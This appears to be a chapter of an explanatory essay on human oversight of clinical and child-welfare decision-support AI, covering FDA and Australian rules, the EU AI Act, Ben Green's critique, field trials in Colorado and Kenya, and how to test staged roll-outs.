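In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from this category. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The opportunity for human review therefore helps exempt a program from regulation in the United States, whereas in the EU it is one of several requirements for high-risk systems.

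The American approach relies more on the clinician. A nurse can easily check a rule such as "breathing rate above 25", but not a score that combines forty inputs. Even when people can see the basis for a recommendation, the experiments on explanations give little reason to expect them to catch its errors.

For software that does count as a device, a maker can ask the FDA to authorise updates in advance. In guidance first finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that the maker's plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one, which is useful for a model that needs regular retraining. But an update can improve accuracy and still make nurses' decisions worse, as in the earlier ward example. To guard against this, the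 maker's plan could include a limit on new errors.

Australia's rules for government agencies deal more directly with the stages of introducing a model. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) contains required criteria, which an agency must satisfy to meet the standard, and recommended ones. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) "encouraged" other agencies to begin applying the standard when it was released in July 2025, which is much weaker than a statutory duty.

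The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35* requires a phased release and suggests sending part of the traffic to the new version or giving it to some users first. It also requires agencies to manage changes properly, which typically includes notifying the people affected and updating their training. Nurses whose model has changed would benefit from both, since people don't reliably notice an update by themselves.

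Rollback, however, is only a recommendation. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36*, agencies should return automatically to the last stable version after a predefined critical failure, and people should decide how to handle other failures. It seems odd to require a small release but not a way to reverse it, because a small release protects people mainly by giving the agency a chance to stop.

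The standard also recommends measures against relying on AI too much or too little, such as random audits and regular feedback on the AI's mistakes. That is broader than Article 14, which mentions only the tendency to rely on the output too much. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 10* also covers human control, including defining which situations a person must supervise and how authorised staff can override a decision or take over. But the Digital Transformation Agency excludes automated decision-making from the standard's scope, so agencies can choose whether to apply these safeguards to software that decides without a person.

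### Four premises and a conclusion

None of these rules sets out a full argument for human oversight, but the following one would justify much of what they require:

1. Users can tell when the model is wrong.
2. They have the time, authority and incentive to act.
3. Their corrections are right more often than not.
4. People can reverse the errors that slip through.

Therefore, human control makes an imperfect model acceptable.

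Small weaknesses in several premises can add up. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Users recognise 50 of the errors and have the time and authority to correct 40. They also override 18 of the 900 correct outputs. Although 69% of their overrides are right (40 of 58), 78 errors remain, 60 that were never corrected and 18 that users introduced. If the organisation can undo half of those before they do harm, 39 people are still harmed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are and how many there would be without the model.

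#### Recognising errors

People use a model because they can't always judge a case well themselves. A nurse who could pick out every false alert and every missed patient would hardly need the model. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports a related concern that people may judge AI decisions badly, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result.

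Overseers can still be useful if they have some information the model lacks, even if they don't know more overall. The nurse can count the man's breaths, and the call workers in Allegheny County could listen to the caller and look up the records. But overseers can catch only errors that leave a sign they can notice, and the missing blood test left none. An organisation should therefore ask what a user would notice about each fault it found in shadow operation. If the user would notice nothing, the organisation needs to repair the fault or add a warning instead of relying on oversight.

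#### Being able to act

A user who recognises an error may be too busy to correct it or may need a supervisor's consent. She may also expect less blame if she follows the model, the incentive Albright described for judges in Kentucky.

The organisation controls most of these conditions, so this premise is the easiest to make true. A hospital can give nurses time to check alerts and promise not to punish an override that was reasonable on the evidence available. Article 26 covers authority and support, but neither it nor Article 14 directly addresses the fear of blame. If the model seems to save time, the hospital also has to resist cutting staff, since nurses may need that time to check the model.

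#### Making better decisions

The bail study is the strongest evidence against relying on overrides, but the child-welfare workers had a better record, which is a reason not to generalise from it. An organisation can measure its own users' overrides and encourage those based on information the model lacks.

Being right "more often than not" when overriding a model is enough only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. Under the 1-in-11 rule for the example ward, a nurse who was right about only 69% of the alerts she dismissed would do considerable harm.

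Some people would defend human control even where it makes decisions less accurate, because a defendant can tell a judge about a circumstance that isn't in any database and can ask her for reasons. This is a serious argument for hearing people before deciding about them, but it doesn't show that human control reduces errors. A government that accepts more errors for the sake of a hearing should say so.

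#### Reversing what slips through

Article 60 requires that the outputs of a system under test can be effectively reversed, but reversing a prediction doesn't necessarily reverse its consequences. If a mistaken prediction puts a defendant in jail for a week, no organisation can give that week back. Such errors can accumulate when outcomes are delayed.

A limited release exposes fewer people to such harm. The stop button in Article 14 also protects later cases, but only if the system can halt in a safe state. On a ward that has cut its nursing posts, a safe halt depends on staffing, which the provider can't build into the software.

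### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, rejects the argument as a basis for regulating governments' use of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and identified two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight these policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without addressing their problems, and allow vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility for the harm.

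The second flaw can make weak oversight worse than none. Suppose a risk score is wrong in 10% of cases. A county would not buy it to make decisions alone, but buys it because a caseworker will check every result. If she catches only a tenth of the errors, the error rate is still 9%, from a tool the county would otherwise have rejected. The county can also blame her for not intervening when something goes wrong.

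Green proposes that institutions, instead of individual overseers, bear the main responsibility. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Human oversight would remain where the evidence supports it.

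The AI Act doesn't go as far. Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, but a description of an override button isn't evidence that people will press it at the right time.

An agency can't fully prove that oversight works before anyone has used the system, because the effect on real decisions appears only in live use. But replaying past cases can show whether staff recognise the model's errors, and a limited release can show whether they correct them. The agency could therefore get approval in two steps, first for a limited release, based on the replay, and then for full use, based on the results of that release. It would have to accept that it might not get the second approval, even after paying for the system.

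The objection that waiting does harm is harder to answer. People are already making these decisions, often badly, and nobody required them to prove their accuracy first. If a court delays an algorithm that would have reduced misconduct at the same release rate, the delay also harms people. Green's approach can account for this if the agency compares the algorithm and its overseers with present practice, rather than with a standard that neither could meet. Where present practice is poor, modest evidence of improvement might be enough to justify a limited rollout, especially if errors are easy to reverse.

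Small agencies would also struggle to produce the evidence, because a replay test with few staff can detect only large effects. Agencies that use the same tool could pool their results, or a national body could run the trial for them, but each agency would still need to check that its staff and data were similar.

Public review has a different weakness, since voters or councillors may approve a tool that harms a minority or reject a good one because of a single notorious error. It can settle whether a community wants an algorithm to influence a decision and how the community weighs one kind of mistake against another. An agency should still gather evidence on whether caseworkers catch the tool's errors, even after a favourable vote.

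## Whether these designs improve outcomes

Ben Green wants agencies to prove that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Researchers have run several field trials in which staff received an AI tool but still made the final decisions, and in two of them children seem to have done better as a result. But these trials compared staff who had the tool with staff who didn't, so they provide little evidence on whether practice, shadow operation or a gradual release made a difference.

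### Four ways to run a ward

Suppose a hospital group ran its wards in four ways and counted how many of every 100 deteriorating patients received help in time. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Patients helped in time |
|---|---|
| Nurses without the model | 60 |
| Model alone, with software calling the rapid response team after every alert | 80 |
| Nurses with the model, introduced overnight | 78 |
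| Nurses with the model, introduced in stages | 86 |

Introducing the model overnight helps the nurses reach 18 more patients, and introducing it in stages instead adds another eight. A trial that compared the first row with the last would find a gain of 26 patients, and the hospital would probably credit all of it to the model.

To find out whether nurses need to check the alerts at all, the hospital would have to compare the nurses' results with those of the model alone. The nurses do better than the model by six patients if they have a staged introduction, but slightly worse without one, although they may spare the team many needless calls.

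The effect of staging is harder to detect than the effect of the tool because it is smaller. The number of deteriorating patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and the factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial needs about 100 patients per group to compare 60% with 78%, and about 360 per group to compare 78% with 86%.

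The hospital would also have to randomise whole wards, since a nurse can't have practised with the model for some of her patients but not others. Patients on the same ward share nurses and routines, so each extra patient adds less information. If each ward has 100 deteriorating patients a year and 2% of the variation in results comes from differences between wards, the trial needs about three times as many patients (1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98). A one-year trial would then need about three wards per group to test the tool and 11 per group to test the staging.

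None of the field trials described below randomised how staff were introduced to the tool or whether they could override it. Online and laboratory experiments have randomised training and the right to change predictions, but their participants were judging reviews or guessing test scores, so the results may not apply to a hospital ward.

### A child-protection trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a field trial of a risk score that staff were free to ignore. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30%. From November 2020 to March 2022, software randomly assigned each family to have its score shown to the team or hidden. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Families kept their assignment if someone reported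 them again, so teams could not see scores for families in the comparison group at any point in the trial.

Like Allegheny County's tool, this one scores each child's risk of entering foster care from 1 to 20. Its scores cover the next two years. A score of 15 means a 14% chance of placement, and a score of 20 means 48%. The model relies mainly on the household's history with child protection and doesn't use the current allegation, so the workers always had important information that the model didn't use.

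Local partners agreed on the model's inputs, and the developers designed the tool around needs workers had expressed. Before the trial, workers trained on examples that showed why they shouldn't decide by the score alone. A child with no history would have a low score, for instance, but state law requires an investigation if the caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse. The tool didn't explain its scores. Managers encouraged but didn't require workers to look at it, and the teams' notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where a score was available.

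Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure the effect on children. They counted visits starting 30 days after random assignment and combined six kinds that can indicate maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergencies, into an index of harm.

| Outcome | Effect of giving teams the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions for injury | 21% lower | 0.068 |
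| Children in the worst 1% of the index | About 60% fewer | 0.004 |

A change of 0.05 standard deviations is about a ninth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who didn't. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 0.10 to almost no effect. The result for injuries isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The result for the worst 1% is much stronger statistically, but Grimon and Mills hadn't registered that test in advance.

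The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. In August 2025, Grimon and Mills (2025) still reported 29% fewer injury admissions. Before the trial, they had chosen which kinds of hospital visit to count but not how to combine them into an index, and an earlier version of the index used five kinds instead of six. A benefit to children is still the most likely interpretation, but its size is uncertain.

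The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved the public $1.25 million by preventing the maltreatment of about 20 children. The estimate comes from the unplanned test of the worst 1%, and some of these children may have suffered maltreatment before the trial. The savings would still exceed the tool's cost if only a quarter of them were real.

### How the score may have helped

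The teams seem to have chosen better among the reports, although they didn't investigate more families overall or investigate children with high scores more often. Children they decided not to investigate later had fewer harmful hospital visits if the team had seen a score, but this difference was only significant at the 10% level. Among the children they did investigate, the share found to have injuries rose from 6% to about 11%.

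The teams' notes suggest a reason. When a score was available, teams mentioned siblings or custody, and used words about time such as "new" or "prior", about 4 percentage points more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could think about how the new report fitted into it. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

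The specific score may not have mattered much. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score reminded teams to consider the family's history. Showing one group random scores would have tested this, as random saliency maps did in the age-guessing experiment, but it would be hard to justify misleading people who are deciding whether a child is safe.

The training may have helped too, but every team had access to it, so the trial can't show by how much. The same workers decided cases with and without a score. If they learned something from the scores and used it for other families, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit. Grimon and Mills found no sign that seeing more scores on a given day affected decisions about that day's other families, but this test wouldn't detect learning over several months.

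The comparison group also served as a shadow test. The software calculated scores for these families but didn't show the scores to the teams, and children with higher hidden scores later had more harmful hospital visits. A hospital could do the same during a limited release by running the model, with its outputs hidden, on the wards that don't yet use it. This would show whether the model still predicts well among patients whose care it hasn't influenced.

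### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The county couldn't let the algorithm decide alone, because state law requires it to investigate some low-scoring children and bars it from investigating some high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children in the comparison group. They divided the children into four groups.

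| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Use the recorded outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| Workers didn't investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigating | Use the recorded outcome |

The assumption in the top right favours the algorithm, because the workers' investigation may have protected some of those children. For the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits. When the assumed benefit was below one standard deviation, workers with the score did better on average than the algorithm did in this best case, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The evidence on children's health therefore doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that workers and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation.

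The algorithm alone was also a weak comparison because its inputs didn't include the reason for each call. A model that could use the allegation might do better on its own. Grimon and Mills argue that the limited inputs may have helped the workers, who knew exactly what they had to add. Leaving out information could make a model worse on its own but more useful to workers, though no trial has yet compared versions with and without that information in this setting.

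The researchers also considered whether the county should have made investigation the default for high scores, as Allegheny County does. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, this fell to 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the reduction). A default would have identified many children in danger before teams had the tool, but far fewer once they could see the scores.

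The tool may also have reduced racial differences. Teams without it investigated Black children more often than other children with similar scores, and this gap was much smaller among children with low scores when teams had the tool. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the overall reduction of 13 percentage points in their investigation rate wasn't statistically significant.

### Do other child-protection studies agree?

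*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors were randomly given a risk score alongside the usual records. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

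The Northampton and Colorado trials both suggest that a score can help people who keep their discretion, though it seems to have helped in different ways. Supervisors in Northampton acted on high scores, whereas the Colorado teams seem to have used the score mainly as a prompt to look at other information. Northampton's fall in later reports is harder to interpret than a fall in hospital visits. A child in foster care lives in a different home, with different people to report on, so the placements could explain part of the fall. Fewer reports also don't show whether those children were better off in foster care.

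Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), in *Algorithms and Decision-making*, report another randomised trial of a similar tool, at a different agency. According to Grimon and Mills, who discuss an earlier version of the paper, team discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat. The trial randomised teams by day, so a family whose first report had no score could get one with its next report. This made the groups less different and, together with disruption from the pandemic, left the trial unable to detect effects on children's later outcomes.

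The effect of a score may also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared how decisions changed in the mornings and in the afternoons, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. This accounts for lasting differences between morning and afternoon cases, but not for differences that arose when the tool was introduced.

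When scores were available, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and assigned more of the cases they accepted to a less intrusive assessment. Decisions about high-risk reports didn't change. The effects were small and came mostly in the first months. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so she had no obvious reason to understate these effects.

A three-month limited release could therefore measure a tool's influence at its peak. That influence may fade because staff lose interest in the scores, or because they learn the patterns and no longer need them. To tell which has happened, an organisation could hide the scores again for a random sample of cases a year later. If decisions on those cases were worse, staff would still be relying on the tool.

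### Sepsis alerts and misleading comparisons

Hospitals often evaluate their models without randomisation. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024), a review of medical trials, cites a widely used sepsis model that performed "substantially worse" than its developer had reported and gave staff "a large burden of alert fatigue". A hospital could discover such poor accuracy in shadow operation. It is harder to find out whether a more accurate model saves lives, because several common comparisons can make a useless alert look effective.

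A hospital might compare patients whose alerts nurses answered quickly with those whose alerts they answered slowly. Suppose a sepsis model raises alerts for 80 patients who have sepsis. Half have typical signs and a 10% risk of death, and the other half have unusual signs and a 30% risk. Suppose a quick response doesn't change the risk of death. Nurses recognise typical cases more easily, so they respond quickly to 30 of the 40 typical cases and 10 of the 40 unusual ones.

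| Response | Typical cases | Unusual cases | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 30 | 10 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 15% |
| Slow | 10 | 30 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 25% |

The death rate is 10 percentage points lower after a quick response, even though responding quickly saved nobody. Researchers can adjust for differences between patients that are in the medical record, but the record may not show how ill a patient looked.

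Comparing death rates before and after the alert's introduction can also mislead, because the alert can change who receives a diagnosis. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with sepsis died in the year before. The alert then leads doctors to diagnose 25 more people with mild sepsis, one of whom dies. The death rate among patients with a sepsis diagnosis falls from 20% to 17% (21 of 125), although the alert prevented no deaths. Counting deaths among all admitted patients would avoid this mistake, but the hospital would still need comparison wards over the same months, as in any limited release.

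### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested a tool called AI Consult, which uses a large language model to read the clinician's notes during the visit and comment on possible problems, rather than to calculate a risk score. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes its display as a traffic light. Green means that the AI found no problem, yellow offers advice on a minor problem, and red warns of a critical one. Clinicians can ignore the advice, much as a nurse can ignore a risk score.

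In one visit, a clinical officer named Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy just had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent the boy home.

In the first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. The error rates are more informative than the survey, because the experiments on explanations showed that people can find help useful without making better decisions.

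Making the tool available wasn't enough in this study. According to the iAfrica article *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, clinicians at first ignored more than 35% of the critical warnings. Managers then coached them and tracked the warnings they disregarded. Two patients died during the study, and reviewers judged that following the AI's alerts could have prevented both deaths. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* itself attributes the results partly to active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool.

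This suggests that support for staff matters, but the study compared clinicians with and without the tool, not with and without coaching. Clinicians might have paid more attention to the warnings over time even without coaching. The share of ignored warnings also doesn't show how many of them clinicians were right to ignore. Coaching that persuaded clinicians to accept every red warning would lower that share even if some of the warnings were wrong.

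### The later randomised trial

A larger trial then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the AI and 51 without it. Because they assigned clinicians instead of patients, an officer who learned from the AI's comments couldn't apply the lesson to patients in the comparison group, as the workers in Colorado could. Officers at the same clinic could still have told each other what they learned. According to ReachMD, a medical news site, both groups used the same electronic records, with the AI feature switched off for the comparison group.

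A panel of six Kenyan family doctors graded the notes and judged that clinicians with the AI produced better diagnoses and treatment plans. But the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that patients' short-term outcomes didn't change significantly. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that hadn't gone away. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient.

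The two results are compatible. WEMU reports 23% fewer treatment failures, but failures were rare, so chance could explain the difference. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial who works for its sponsor, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. If 2% of patients have a treatment failure, then by the formula above, detecting a 23% reduction would take about 26,000 patients and detecting a 10% reduction about 146,000, even before allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician. If the true failure rate was near 2%, Mateen's figure therefore corresponds to a benefit much smaller than 23%.

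The better grades for decisions may also overstate the improvement in care, because the panel graded clinicians' notes and the AI points out gaps in those notes. A clinician who adds a missing detail after a prompt will get a better grade even if she doesn't treat the patient differently. However, measuring outcomes at 14 days can miss real benefits. The baby with the heart defect, for example, might well have seemed fine two weeks later even if Njeri had sent him home.

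Uganda's health ministry is introducing an AI tool for patients with fevers in clearer stages. According to *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, the AI ran silently for four months while village health workers made their own assessments. The workers will see its interpretations during the next three months. A workshop after the silent phase found very high agreement between the AI and the workers, but nobody has published the figures. Agreement doesn't show that the AI is accurate, since it and the workers could make the same mistakes. The silent phase exposed shortages of tests, unreliable internet connections and gaps in supervision, which would have limited the tool's usefulness however accurate it was.

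### Why most published trials are positive

The modest results from Colorado and Kenya look disappointing beside those in the wider medical literature. Han and colleagues found 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice published between 2018 and November 2023. In 70 of them (81%), the result for the main outcome was favourable, though in five of these that meant only that the AI or the assisted clinicians did no worse than the comparison group.

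Most of these trials measured something closer to the AI's task than to patients' health. In 46 of the 86, the main outcome concerned diagnosis, such as how many growths doctors found during a bowel examination. Gastroenterology accounted for 37 trials, and four groups ran 24 of these. Doctors can immediately check a suspicious growth that a camera system marks, whereas a ward alert forecasts an event that may not happen. The trials were also small, with a median of 359 patients, and 54 each used a single centre.

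A prediction is less likely to improve outcomes if nobody acts on it. In one of the trials, an AI system identified patients with an irregular heartbeat who were at high risk of stroke, but doctors didn't prescribe more drugs to prevent clots. In another, predictions of which cancer patients might die led doctors and patients to have more conversations about serious illness. Doctors need less confidence in a prediction to have a conversation than to prescribe a drug that can cause bleeding, which may be one reason for the difference.

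Some failed trials are probably missing from the literature too. Han and colleagues consider publication bias likely, but they can't say how large it is. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers had run 150 trials, of which 75 succeeded, and had published 70 of the successes and 16 of the failures. The published success rate would be the same 81%, although the true rate was 50%. An organisation that wants to know how often such tools work could check how many registered trials never reported a result.

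The 81% success rate doesn't show that clinicians add anything to the AI's performance, because none of the trial categories compares assisted clinicians with the AI alone. Of the 86 trials, 58 compared clinicians who had AI assistance with clinicians who didn't, 20 compared AI with routine care, and eight compared AI alone with clinicians.

In the earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people did better with the AI's help than without it, but the AI did better still on its own. On the beer reviews, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

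According to Grimon and Mills, a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggests that people and AI are more likely to do better together than either would alone when the people know more about the task than the AI and know where their advantage lies. The Colorado workers had heard the allegation and knew that the model hadn't used it, while most of the bail judges had much the same information as their algorithm. This difference is consistent with the studies' different results, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

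### Testing the introduction itself

Trials of AI can go out of date quickly. The Kenyan trial tested a version built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the trial's results appeared two years later. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, argue that conventional randomised trials are too slow and rigid for models that change. They recommend that hospitals continuously monitor a model's technical performance and its apparent effect on patients, and decide in advance which warning signs should trigger a new trial, which could adapt as results came in.

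Evidence about how to introduce a model might stay useful for longer than evidence about the model itself, since a hospital can use the same practice sessions for the model's next version. A hospital group that has already decided to adopt a model could collect this evidence during the roll-out. It could give the model to all 22 of its wards on the same day, but have nurses on 11 randomly chosen wards practise beforehand by replaying past cases. This trial wouldn't withhold the model from any patients.

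Twenty-two wards would be enough only if practice helped as much as staging does in the invented example. The group could also measure what share of the alerts that nurses dismiss turn out to be real. This would show sooner whether practice affects nurses' judgement, but not whether more patients survive. The group should also record how many alerts nurses dismiss, because nurses who dismiss almost none would score well without exercising any judgement.
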